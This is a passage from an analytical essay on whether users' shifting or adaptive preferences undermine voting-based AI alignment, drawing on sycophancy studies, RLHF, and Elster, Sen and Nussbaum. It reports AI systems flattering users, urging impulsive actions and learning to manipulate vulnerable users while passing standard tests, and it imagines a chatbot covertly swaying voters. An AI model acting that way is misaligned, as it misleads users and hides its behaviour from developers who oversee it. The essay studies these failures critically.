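Personal disputes seem to work differently. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Across 11 models, AI systems endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. In an experiment described in an earlier version of the paper, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic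 chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

The comparison is between two chatbots, so part of that gap may come from the critical one making people doubt themselves. The gap is also a change in how people judged one quarrel, which doesn't show that they came to care less about their friends or more about being right.

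The same participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher for quality and were more willing to use that chatbot again. This is evidence that they like validation, but they may well have liked it before the study. To show that chatbots create or strengthen this preference, researchers would have to find that people like candid answers less after weeks of flattery than they did before.

### What training on approval produces

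If users already like agreement, a system can learn to agree with them without changing them. There is much better evidence that user feedback shapes systems than that systems change users.

The best-known case is OpenAI's late April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

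In a trial before the release, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off. The company in effect let the users' vote decide, and later concluded that the result was wrong. OpenAI's diagnosis is an early assessment of several changes made at once, so it doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings alone.

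In an earlier statement, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help if users come to regret being flattered, but it would help less if flattery changed what satisfied them.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how a modest bias among raters can grow during training. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim with probability $p$, and the reward model scores agreeing answers higher than correcting ones by $\Delta$. If all answers of the same type score alike, the idealised formula for a trained system gives a new probability of

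$$\frac{p\,e^{\beta\Delta}}{p\,e^{\beta\Delta} + (1 - p)}$$

where $\beta$ again sets how strongly training favours high scores. With $p = 0.3$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, the model agrees 54% of the time when $\beta$ is 2, and 76% when $\beta$ is 4. The raters' bias is the same in both cases.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the system more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

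Shapira and colleagues attribute the problem to the raters' preferences rather than to a failure to model them. A reward model that favours agreement may accurately reflect the raters' choices. Their proposed correction penalises agreement with a false claim, which requires someone to know that the claim is false. There is no equivalent correction for a user who simply enjoys praise. They also conjecture, but do not test, that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts. If so, everyday users' ratings would be worse feedback than those of independent raters.

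In 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot learned to pick out the few simulated users who would reward bad advice. In a political test, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. The manipulative models often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer could miss the change.

### Whether views converge

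These findings have conflicting implications for whether AI systems will make people's views more alike. Opinions should converge if a chatbot argues for the same position with everyone, particularly if it is good at persuading opponents. But a sycophantic chatbot agrees with what each user already believes, which should preserve or deepen disagreements.

The persuasion experiments can't show whether chatbots in ordinary use do more to bring people's views together or to push them apart, because the researchers decided which side each chatbot took. In the simulations by Qiu and colleagues, opinions clustered around one point, but the simulations assumed an authority that summarised the whole group's views. The result may not apply to a chatbot that adapts to each user. Which effect is stronger matters for voting models, since convergence would give the vote a clear winner that the AI system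 had partly created, while deeper disagreement would leave more people on the losing side.

### The full loop

The strongest form of the objection to independence requires a feedback loop in which a deployed system changes what people prefer, they give different feedback as a result, developers retrain the system on that feedback, and the new version changes people's preferences further. None of these studies measures the whole loop.

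Costello and colleagues come close to linking the first two steps. People who talked to the chatbot promoting a conspiracy rated it as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than people who talked to the one arguing against it. Training on those ratings could favour the chatbot that promoted the conspiracy, much as in Bob's case. But the researchers didn't train on them, and people may have liked that chatbot's manner whether or not it convinced them. Cheng and colleagues argue that positive feedback from users can amplify sycophancy, but they didn't measure this. Williams and colleagues did retrain their chatbot repeatedly, but on simulated users who didn't carry changed preferences from one round to the next.

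Even if every step is real, the loop might fade out. Suppose that something raises users' taste for flattery by 1 point. Retraining on their ratings makes the chatbot more flattering, and talking to it raises their taste by another $g$ points, which leads to a further rise of $g^2$, and so on. If $g$ is below 1, the total is

$$1 + g + g^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1 - g}$$

With $g = 0.1$, the loop adds about 11% to the original change, and with $g = 0.5$, it doubles the change. If $g$ is 1 or more, the taste keeps growing until something else stops it. The experiments give no estimate of $g$, but most persuasive effects fade, which is a reason to expect a lower value than a single conversation would suggest.

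A developer could estimate how strongly a chatbot changes its users' preferences and is then shaped by them in a feedback loop by randomly assigning users to three versions for several months. One version would never change, another would regularly retrain on its own users' ratings, and the third would retrain on ratings from people who don't use it. Every few weeks, all the users would judge the same fixed set of answers, some candid and some flattering. If the preference for flattering answers grew faster among users of the self-trained version than in the other two groups, and each retraining widened the gap, that would be direct evidence of the loop.

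## Preferences shaped by poor options

Poor options can also change what people want, even if nobody argues with them or flatters them. Someone who has only ever had bad service may stop hoping for better, and a vote then records their low expectations as a preference. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) asked why a society should choose by what people want if their options have already shaped those wants. The dispute is over whether anyone can correct for such adaptive preferences without replacing other people's values with their own.

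### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too green to eat. A utilitarian who only adds up satisfied wants would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox. Elster objects that the fox rejects the grapes only because it is convinced it can't have them, so its preference can hardly justify the arrangement that produced it. If such foxes voted on whether to buy a ladder, they would vote against it because they think the grapes aren't worth reaching.

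Elster doesn't distrust every change of this sort. A Buddhist who works for years to stop craving things has also adjusted their desires to their circumstances, but deliberately, which Elster calls character planning. The fox's preference changes through a process it neither controls nor notices.

Nussbaum (2000), in *Women and Human Development*, describes what else Elster excludes, including desires that other people deliberately induce and changes that come from learning. Learning tends to be permanent, while adaptation reverses when circumstances change back. For example, someone who prefers the city while living in the city and the country while living in the country has adapted, but someone who has lived in both and prefers the city from either place has probably learned something.

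### Hardship that people don't report

The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. Deprived people may be used to inequality, unaware that things could change, or without hope that they will. Sen (1987), in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts*, says that "cutting desires to shape" is sensible because it can save them from serious disappointment. But their hardship then hardly shows in measures of happiness or satisfied desire. Observers had reported that a typical rural Indian woman, if asked about her welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer about her family's welfare instead. Sen replies that illness and undernourishment are bad for people whatever they say about these conditions. India would have had about 30 million more women if its ratio of women to men had matched the African average.

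Elsewhere Sen cited a health survey from Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Far fewer widows than widowers described their health as poor, and it is hard to believe that the widows were so much healthier. But this was one survey in one place, and the pattern doesn't always hold. In India's National Sample Survey of 2004, illness was about 13% more common among older widows than among older widowers, though the widows were much less likely to seek treatment. People who are badly off sometimes under-report their troubles, but a developer can't assume that they always do.

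Low demands can also bring about the treatment that people have adapted to. Sen describes the household as a bargain, in which a person who attaches less value to their own well-being gets a worse deal. Sen gives no formula for this, but the mathematician John Nash's model of bargaining shows how it could work. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. Suppose a wife and husband divide 10 units of food, she gets $x$, and without an agreement both get nothing. If each cares only about their own food, the solution maximises

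$$x\,(10 - x)$$

and she gets 5 units. If she instead counts her husband's food as a quarter of her own interest, it maximises

$$\big(0.75x + 0.25(10 - x)\big)(10 - x)$$

and she gets 2.5. Sen adds that whoever does well in one round tends to start the next in a stronger position. Her small share may therefore lower what she asks for later.

### Wrongly formed, or bad for the person

Elster's account is procedural, because he faults preferences for how they arose. Nussbaum thinks this condemns too many preferences. As a child she wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and like most people with such ambitions she adjusted to what she could do. Children who want to fly like birds also give up that wish and are probably better off. Both changes follow the pattern of the sour grapes fable, but neither seems to need correcting.

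A procedural account can also be too permissive. Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay. She didn't protest, because she knew that this was how things were and would be. If Jayamma had thought it over and decided not to waste her energy on anger, Elster would call that character planning. Her preference would then pass his test, even though the wages would be just as unfair.

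Nussbaum's own account is substantive, meaning that she judges a preference by what it is for. She faults a preference if it conflicts with certain things that everyone should be able to do or be, such as being healthy and safe from violence. On this view, getting used to dirty water is a problem but giving up opera isn't. She also argues that supposedly neutral procedures depend on some view of what is good. One example is cognitive psychotherapy, which Brandt applied to a man who grew up poor, became wealthy, and still bought second-hand clothes and ate stale bread. Calling the man's desire for savings exaggerated requires an opinion about how much a person should save.

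An obvious objection is that a philosopher's list replaces the voters. Nussbaum has two main replies. First, the list protects what people are able to do but leaves them free not to do it, so someone with enough food may still fast. Second, what people want still provides some support for the list. Nussbaum visited severely malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme, they had apparently felt no anger about their conditions and hadn't considered themselves malnourished. Afterwards they demanded clean water, electricity and a health visitor, and wouldn't have chosen to return to their old lives.

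This looks like learning by Elster's test, but the evidence isn't very strong. Nussbaum's account of how the women felt earlier is retrospective. When she asked what had changed most, they answered "as if in chorus", which may be what people do when a visitor asks about a government programme. A critic could say that the programme had only taught them new wants. That is less plausible where the women had been mistaken about a medical fact, such as whether they were malnourished.

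Nussbaum also notes that women living under oppression often say one thing publicly and another to people they trust. So an answer that sounds contented may come from someone who has adapted, who doesn't know what else is possible, or who is afraid to complain. Privacy would help those who are afraid, and information would help those who don't know the alternatives.

The philosopher Serene Khader combines parts of both accounts in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). For Khader, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we can expect it to change under better conditions. The last criterion makes the diagnosis a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Khader also rejects the idea that people with such preferences can't think for themselves. Many are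 choosing the best of their bad options, and may accept a loss in one part of life to protect something in another.

### One assistant, two sets of expectations

Gabriel brought this problem into AI alignment. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they wrongly believe they aren't entitled to more. An AI system that follows their preferences could then act on data that "reflects entrenched discrimination". Gabriel bases this argument on Sen's work on poverty and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs in feedback to AI systems.

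A made-up case shows what it would mean for a vote. A benefits office runs an AI assistant that answers six questions in ten correctly. Of its 100 users, 60 live where the old office rarely answered at all, and they rate the assistant 8 out of 10. The other 40 are used to good service and rate it 4. The office will replace any assistant that averages below 6. This one averages

$$0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 4 = 6.4$$

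and stays.

Checking for consistency wouldn't help, because the 60 users might give an 8 every week, under every wording, and a filter for unreliable raters would keep them all. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, cites Sen on how society shapes people's preferences, then objects to relying purely on preferences because they are unstable. Here, the problem is that they may be too stable. Asking about happiness instead might not help either, since adaptation is a common reason for rejecting happiness as an account of well-being, according to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*.

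The office could respond in four ways.

| Response | Result | Whom it overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Count every score as given | Average 6.4, assistant stays | Nobody's score, though the 40 lose |
| Give the 60 half weight | Average 5.7, assistant goes | The 60 |
| Let everyone try a better assistant, then ask again | Average 4.6 if the 60 now give it a 5 | Nobody, if the new scores count |
| Require nine correct answers in ten, whatever the scores | Assistant goes | Anyone content with less |

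Counting the scores as given respects what people said, and it may be right. For someone who used to get no answers, six correct answers in ten is a real improvement, and an 8 could be a fair report of that. The two groups might agree about how good the assistant is and differ only in what they compare it with. But taking the scores at face value leaves the office with no reason to improve. If it spends its budget wherever scores are lowest, the money goes to the 40 users who already had good service. An assistant could also earn high scores by staying mediocre until nobody expects more. Kanwal and Tran make the general point that satisfying expressed preferences can't distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that gains their compliance by shaping what they want.

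To discount scores, the office has to decide whose are distorted and by how much. If it gives the 60 users any weight below two thirds, the assistant gets replaced, but the office can't tell from the ratings whether the right weight is 0.6 or 0.7. Knowing that users faced hardship doesn't show which way to correct their scores either, since Brandt's thrifty millionaire reacted to past hardship by wanting more. The 40 users' preferences are also shaped by their options, and perhaps good service has made them impossible to please. The office needs a standard from outside the ratings to treat their 4 as the accurate score.

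Asking users to rate the original assistant again after they have used a better one lets them correct their scores. The original assistant fails if the 60 users' average drops below about 7.3, so even a small drop in their scores would be enough. If they still give it an 8 after a month with the better assistant, the case for calling their score adaptive is much weaker. Asking again fits Khader's definition well because it tests the prediction that better conditions would change the preference. A side-by-side comparison might partly test the same prediction, since people who rate a mediocre assistant highly can still prefer a better one when they see it.

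However, whoever picks the alternatives for the trial influences the result, and a short trial may not undo years of low expectations. Someone like the fox might even find fault with the better assistant, having decided that such things aren't for people like them. Showing people something they won't get also brings back the disappointment they had avoided by wanting less. The office should probably run the trial only if it is prepared to act on the result.

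### Protecting some interests whatever the vote

A minimum standard doesn't require anyone to judge how the users formed their preferences. It applies to the demanding 40 as much as to the contented 60, and everything else, such as the assistant's tone, can still be based on the ratings. Gabriel makes a similar but more general proposal, that AI shouldn't act against human interests. He treats this as a rough boundary condition alongside safety. He thinks people disagree less about the core elements of well-being, such as health, security and education, than about what it is rational to want. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) applies Nussbaum's theory to AI and quotes her on protecting freedoms "so central that their removal makes a life not worthy of human dignity".

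That is a high bar, and most disputes about chatbots don't come near it. Wrong answers about benefits could meet it if they led people to lose their food or housing. Adaptation doesn't justify a developer in overriding anyone's preferences about how long or warm an answer should be, because disputes about those can't meet the bar.

Protections can also conflict with a preference that everyone shares. Nussbaum recalls a result that Sen proved in 1970, usually illustrated with two neighbours, Prude and Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it than let Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it than leave it unread. If each has a protected right to decide what they read, Lewd will read it and Prude won't, although both would prefer the reverse. So a developer who guarantees people even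 a small area of personal choice must be willing to reject a unanimous vote in some cases. Nussbaum counts this against making preferences the only basis for social choice. Rejecting unanimous preferences seems acceptable for the sake of a short list of protections, but it is also a good reason to keep the list short.

Gabriel warned that, in practice, it may also be hard to guarantee respect for rights in a system trained mainly to maximise a score. One promising method requires the limits to be written out in full beforehand, and even then the system tends to meet them only approximately. A requirement like "treat people with dignity" is harder to check than one like "nine correct answers in ten".

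Someone also has to write the standard. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that AI systems should follow norms that suit their social roles and that everyone with a stake has negotiated and agreed to. They want these norms to replace aggregated preferences, because those may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. The benefits office would then ask users what an adviser owes the people it advises, as well as how satisfied they are. A person may be content with an assistant and still think it ought to get the rules right. But someone who has adapted deeply enough to poor options may also think they are owed little. Before her village's programme, a woman in Andhra Pradesh might not have said she was owed clean water.

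### Silencing people twice

The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse. The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Amartya Sen as paternalist* makes the classical liberal objection that Sen's refusal to always trust people's choices points towards a dangerous paternalism. An egalitarian can object that poor conditions have already lowered what disadvantaged people ask for, and that a developer who discounts their answers because of those conditions takes away their say as well.

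For example, suppose the benefits office replaces the assistant and holds a vote on whether the new one should work by phone or through an app. The 60 users want the phone and the 40 want the app. With equal votes the phone wins, but if the office still gives the 60 users' votes half weight, the app wins by 40 to 30. Any weight low enough to get rid of the old assistant would also make the 60 users lose this vote, although nothing suggests that poor options shaped their preference for the phone. The office could avoid this by discounting only their scores for quality, but it would then be deciding, question by question, when to count their votes in full.

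Khader argues that outsiders who suspect a preference is adaptive should treat the suspicion as a reason to talk with the people who hold the preference, and work out with them whether it serves them and what should change. In the assistant's case, the office would tell a group of the 60 users that four answers in ten are wrong and ask what harm those errors have done them. Some might say that they had no idea. Others might explain that they check every answer with a neighbour anyway and would rather the money went on a second phone line. The office couldn't have learned that from a rating of 8, and it would have been wrong to treat those users' contentment as a defect.

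These meetings have the same limits as the deliberative polls, and people who depend on the office may also be reluctant to criticise it in front of its staff, so it would help if someone else ran them. Still, participants can reject the diagnosis, which they cannot do when a formula discounts their scores. If they know the facts and have a realistic alternative but still prefer the old assistant, the office should count their scores in full. It may still insist on the minimum standard, but it should then say openly that it is overruling them.

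## Whether unstable preferences are a special problem for voting

The benefits office could stop counting ratings and write its own rules for the assistant. Users' low expectations would no longer determine how the assistant answers, but somebody would still have to choose the rules and judge whether each answer follows them. Those people may also be swayed by wording, change their minds, or pick up views from AI systems. If every method of learning from people has this weakness, it is a poor reason to replace voting with another method.

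To find out, we can check five alternatives against existence, invariance and independence, the three parts of the fixed-input assumption.

### Five ways to avoid a vote

Fitting a separate reward model to each user avoids combining different people's preferences, but one person's preferences can also conflict with each other. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) imagine someone choosing a holiday who prefers the beach to the mountains for their health, the mountains to a foreign city for adventure, and the city to the beach for learning. A reward model gives each holiday one score, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle. Leibo and colleagues apply Arrow's theorem to a single person, with the influences on that person in place of the voters. Someone could escape the theorem by always following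 the same influence, but would then be a kind of fanatic.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are more hopeful about narrow tasks. They think people usually know how to trade one value against another in tasks like travel planning, and that a single score can work there. But a personal system learns from the same person it keeps influencing. If that person's mind changes, the whole result changes, whereas in a large vote only one ballot among many would change.

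In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, and a language model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them and is then trained on the revisions. The principles are written before any user answers a question and stay the same if users change, so Bob couldn't get the system to show him conspiracy theories by coming to like them. However, the list doesn't specify how to apply the principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that many principles in use are vague and that some conflict, such as one about long-run risks to humanity and another about respecting people's independence. It suggests that developers who start from different language models could get quite different systems from the same list.

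The reverse process, fitting a list of principles to existing preference data, has a similar problem. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports lists that reproduce the data equally well but differ substantially in meaning. Even with one list, a developer who uses principles instead of counting people's votes still has to choose a voting rule for the principles, and the result depends on that rule. Suppose the most important of three principles favours answer A and the other two favour B. A wins if the most important principle decides, but B wins if each principle has one vote.

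*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes constitutional AI as a move to judgment aggregation, which combines judgments about connected questions. Suppose the system should give an answer only if it is both accurate and harmless. One judge thinks the answer is both, another thinks it is only accurate, and a third thinks it is only harmless. Two of the three judges find it accurate and two find it harmless, but only one thinks the system should give it.

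Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences and base their proposal on this. They argue that people apply concepts such as honesty or helpfulness to their options, weigh these against each other where they can, and only then form a preference. They conclude that a preference is evidence of what people value and shouldn't itself be the target of alignment. They add that raters in RLHF mostly judge how well an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than voting for the answer they would want as users.

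For a general assistant, the standard they want people to negotiate would be the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't pretend to know which option is best when a choice is hard and who lets people's values change without manipulating them. This gives more guidance than scores do. An assistant that met the standard wouldn't push conspiracy theories on Bob, and it could avoid doing so without deciding which of his two sets of preferences was correct.

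Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal still depends on human judgment, both in training systems and in choosing norms. They suggest training systems to comply with human judgments of ideal assistance, but a rater might pick A over B when comparing them side by side and grade B higher when scoring each separately. If stakeholders haven't reached an agreement, the proposal would allow norms that people hypothetically would agree to, which somebody has to work out on their behalf. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that negotiators who hold harmful values may simply endorse them.

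Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle*, start from what developers owe to the people their systems affect. Those people have different beliefs about value, so developers need principles they can justify to all of them. Gabriel and Keeling think these principles should come from fair processes. People can bring a claim to such a process without a complete ranking of outcomes, but the process also influences what they choose. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice*, ran five studies with 2,508 participants, some of whom chose a principle for an AI system without knowing what position they would occupy. Those participants chose to prioritise the worst-off more often than participants who knew their position, and were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. Greater attention to fairness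 explained the difference, while political views and attitudes to risk did not.

So the answers depended on the procedure, as they do in framing experiments. But here there is a good reason to prefer the procedure in which people don't know their position, because they can't favour themselves. This reason holds even if the procedure doesn't reveal what they wanted all along. The fourth premise of the argument against voting models is only that no procedure is privileged as a record of people's real preferences, so a procedure can still be privileged because it is fair.

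Leibo and colleagues reject aligning AI systems with anyone's goals and would have them learn what is appropriate in each setting. Much of what is appropriate is convention, which people follow because others do, such as saying "hello" when they pick up the phone. Some of it is backed by widespread approval and disapproval, which makes it a norm. Leibo and colleagues don't need to assume that people have preferences beforehand, because they see preferences as largely the product of social life. They quote the philosopher J. L. Mackie, who thought that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, and not the other way round. They also expect answers to vary with context, since a comedy-writing assistant and a teaching assistant should behave differently.

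Independence is the weak point, because an AI system's own behaviour can become a precedent. Suppose 60% of the examples people see follow custom X and 40% follow custom Y. An AI system always follows the commoner custom and soon produces half of all examples. X's share becomes

$$0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.8$$

If people copy each custom as often as they see it, X's share rises to 90% in the next round. Nobody has argued for X, and the system has only done what was already usual. Leibo and colleagues also acknowledge that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour.

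| Alternative | Existence | Invariance | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user's reward | Assumes the user has a consistent ranking | The format can change what the system learns | Weak, because the system learns from the person it influences |
| Developer's principles | Users need no ranking | Different models can apply the same text differently | Strong while the text stays fixed |
| Negotiated role norms | People need a view of the role, which they may form while negotiating | The wording can affect the agreement and judgments of compliance | Systems can influence the negotiators |
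| Fair treatment of claims | People need claims but no complete ranking | The process affects the principles, though fairness can favour one process | Systems can influence what people think they are owed |
| Learned convention | Needs no earlier preferences | Expects judgments to vary with context | Weak, because the system's behaviour becomes precedent |

None of the five avoids human judgment altogether, and the change of target may be smaller in practice than in theory. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. A project that replaces the word "preferences" with "values" but collects the same comparisons still has the same problem.

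The alternatives still have some advantages. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that models of preference record what people choose but not why, so a society's rejection of slavery looks like an arbitrary change of taste. When a norm comes with reasons, those reasons can at least be used to explain why the change was an improvement. But this is an advantage over all preference-based methods, including a personal reward model, and a group can vote on norms and the reasons for them.

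### What a vote has to lose

Developers who hold a vote usually want to claim that the public supports the result. That claim is harder to defend if a different question would have produced a different winner. Developers who write their own principles don't make this claim, so unstable public preferences don't raise the same problem for them.

But they need some other source of authority. *The argument*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that whoever writes a constitution "writes themselves into it". In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue that crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI all lack enough justification and political legitimacy where people reasonably disagree. A company doesn't make its principles legitimate by consulting no one. Negotiated norms draw their authority from people's agreement, so if the negotiators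 would have rejected the same terms in a different wording, that authority is as doubtful as a vote's. The objection to authority therefore applies to every method that appeals to public consent, of which voting is the clearest example.

Unstable preferences could also weaken two of social choice theory's standard safeguards. One is strategy-proofness, which means nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences. The Borda count lacks this property. In the 23-rater example, C wins with 25 points to B's 24. Nine raters rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them report C last instead, C drops to 23 points, A rises to 22, and B, their first choice, wins.

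Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, look for rules without this weakness. They represent person $n$'s preferences by a list of weights $\theta_n$ and the effects of the trained system by another list, $\mu$, which depends on what everyone reports. A person's welfare is the product of the two lists. A rule is strategy-proof if, for every $\theta_n$, every false report $\theta'_n$ and whatever the others report,

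$$\mathbb{E}\big[\theta_n^\top \mu(\theta_n, \theta_{-n})\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\big[\theta_n^\top \mu(\theta'_n, \theta_{-n})\big]$$

where $\theta_{-n}$ stands for the other people's reports. They prove that holding a separate vote on each choice the system will face is strategy-proof. So is random dictatorship, which picks one person by lot and follows that person's preferences.

The same $\theta_n$ appears on both sides of the inequality because the definition uses a single true preference to evaluate both the honest report and the false one. If people construct their preferences, that single true preference may not exist. Perhaps the two raters who moved C to last place really rank it second when they compare answers side by side and last when they grade them. Then neither report is a lie, and nobody can say whether the raters manipulated the vote.

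A defender can reasonably reply that the inequality holds for every possible $\theta_n$, so whatever preference a rater has while answering, they can't do better, by that preference, than to report it. This is still useful because raters don't need to guess how others will vote. But the guarantee covers only the preferences raters have when they vote. A rater who likes blunt answers when voting and gentle ones when using the chatbot might have been better off giving a false report. Strategy-proofness also doesn't protect against a developer who words the question to favour one side, since every rater can answer honestly and the developer still gets the result it wanted.

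The other safeguard is independence of irrelevant alternatives, Arrow's condition that a group's ranking of two options must depend only on how individuals rank those two. The condition restricts only the voting rule, so it doesn't stop a third option from changing how individuals rank the two. Leibo and colleagues point to well-known experiments in which this happens.

Suppose three of five raters prefer a candid answer, A, to a warm one, B. The developer then adds C, a clumsier version of B. B looks better next to C, and two of A's supporters now rank B above A. A had won three to two, but now B wins four to one. Majority rule satisfied Arrow's condition both times, because it used only the raters' rankings of A and B. The condition is meant to stop an extra option from changing the result between the other two, but C changed that result by changing the raters' preferences.

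Adding an option C can also change whether one user with a personal reward model prefers A or B, so context effects aren't peculiar to voting. The Borda count violates Arrow's condition even when preferences are stable, so ordinary RLHF never had this safeguard. Leibo and colleagues don't find the failure shocking in one person, because everyone knows people aren't always rational. It is more worrying in a group, since someone who wants B to win can add C on purpose. A developer can check whether C changes the result by asking some raters about A and B without it.

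### One result for everyone

When users vote on a shared system, a small change in preferences can change the system for everyone. Suppose rewording the question moves 2% of users from A to B. If each user has a personal system, only those 2% get a different one. If they all share a system chosen by majority vote, everyone gets a different one when A's support falls from 51% to 49%, but nobody does when it falls from 60% to 58%.

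A shared vote is therefore more sensitive to wording than personal systems are near a tie, and less sensitive elsewhere. If A's support is equally likely to start at any level, a 2-point drop has about a 2% chance of taking it below half. On average, the wording then changes the system for about 2% of users, the same as with personal systems, but with a vote it occasionally changes the system for everyone. Voting does worse on contested questions. If A's support is equally likely to start anywhere between 40% and 60%, the chance is 10%, so the wording affects five times as many users on average as with personal systems.

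Contested questions are the ones most likely to need a vote, so this is a real disadvantage. But it comes from everyone sharing one result, and a committee that adopts a principle by one vote has the same problem. Some voting rules avoid it. Under random dictatorship, the new wording would only reduce A's chance of winning from 51% to 49%. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a single trained model can match the average effects of such a lottery, so the developer wouldn't have to let one person's preferences decide everything. A mixture like this may be fine for a choice of tone, but it is less attractive for a rule that people need to rely on, such as one about when the system may disclose what they told it.

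### Finding the popular will or deciding fairly

Two defences of voting rely on its inputs in different ways. The first is that the public wants something and voting reveals what it is. This defence requires all three parts of the fixed-input assumption to hold.

A defender could instead claim only that people who have to share a system disagree, and that an equal vote for each of them is a fair way to decide. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) take a similar position in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*. They use social choice theory to analyse how the public could control AI systems, including whether to build a system at all, what data it uses and what objectives it is trained on. They deny that this reduces democracy to adding up preferences, and they expect people to need deliberation to form preferences about such technical questions. Leibo and colleagues, who have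 doubts about alignment, think that societies hold together through ways of resolving conflict and not through shared goals. Voting can be one of those ways, and it doesn't require the losing side to believe that it really wanted the result.

The claim to fairness doesn't require everyone to have a preference before the vote, but the answers still have to make the vote better than a coin toss. Suppose 1,000 users vote, of whom 300 firmly prefer A, 100 firmly prefer B, and 600 decide on the spot. If the 600 split evenly, A wins by 600 to 400, and the result is decided by the users with firm views, whom a coin toss would have ignored. But if the wording leads more than two thirds of the 600 to choose B, B wins. The vote gives weight to firm preferences only if the wording doesn't push the other users toward one option.

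So a fair vote needs a fair question, which is easier to get than a question that reveals people's true preferences. Both sides could agree on the wording before anyone knows whom it helps, much as participants in the study by Weidinger and colleagues chose a principle before they knew their position. If two equally fair formats pick different winners, the winner under whichever format the group agreed to use is legitimate. The discrepancy is awkward for the claim that a vote reveals the popular will, but a vote can still settle a dispute, just as an election can be legitimate even if another reasonable electoral system would have produced a different parliament.

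Influence is a more serious problem for the fairness defence. In the earlier example of five users, the chatbot obeyed every vote but slipped advocacy for approach X into its answers. That looks unfair, because one party affected by the result had private access to all the voters. We can object to this without saying what any of the five truly preferred. Elections allow persuasion too, but the parties can usually see and answer each other's arguments, whereas an opponent of X can't answer what the chatbot tells each user alone.

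A fair vote also has to give the losers more than the result. Schuster and Kilov suggest that AI systems should be accountable in the way that unelected officials are. People accept many controversial decisions by public health officials because elected bodies oversee these officials and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. This kind of accountability requires less of the public than ranking every possible answer. A vote could decide which policy a chatbot follows, and anyone harmed by the policy could demand reasons and appeal. Framing might also influence the people who hear the appeal, but they would have to defend their decision in public, which raters almost never do.

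The objection is therefore strongest against voting as a way of finding the popular will, at least on questions where the format or the system can change many answers. Voting can still be a fair way to decide, but whether it is fair has little to do with the choice between the Borda count and other voting rules. A developer who says "users want A" needs to show that A wins under every reasonable way of asking. Saying "A won a fair vote" instead requires showing that neither the company nor its chatbot had been trying to sway the voters, which is much easier to show before the chatbot has a hundred million users.
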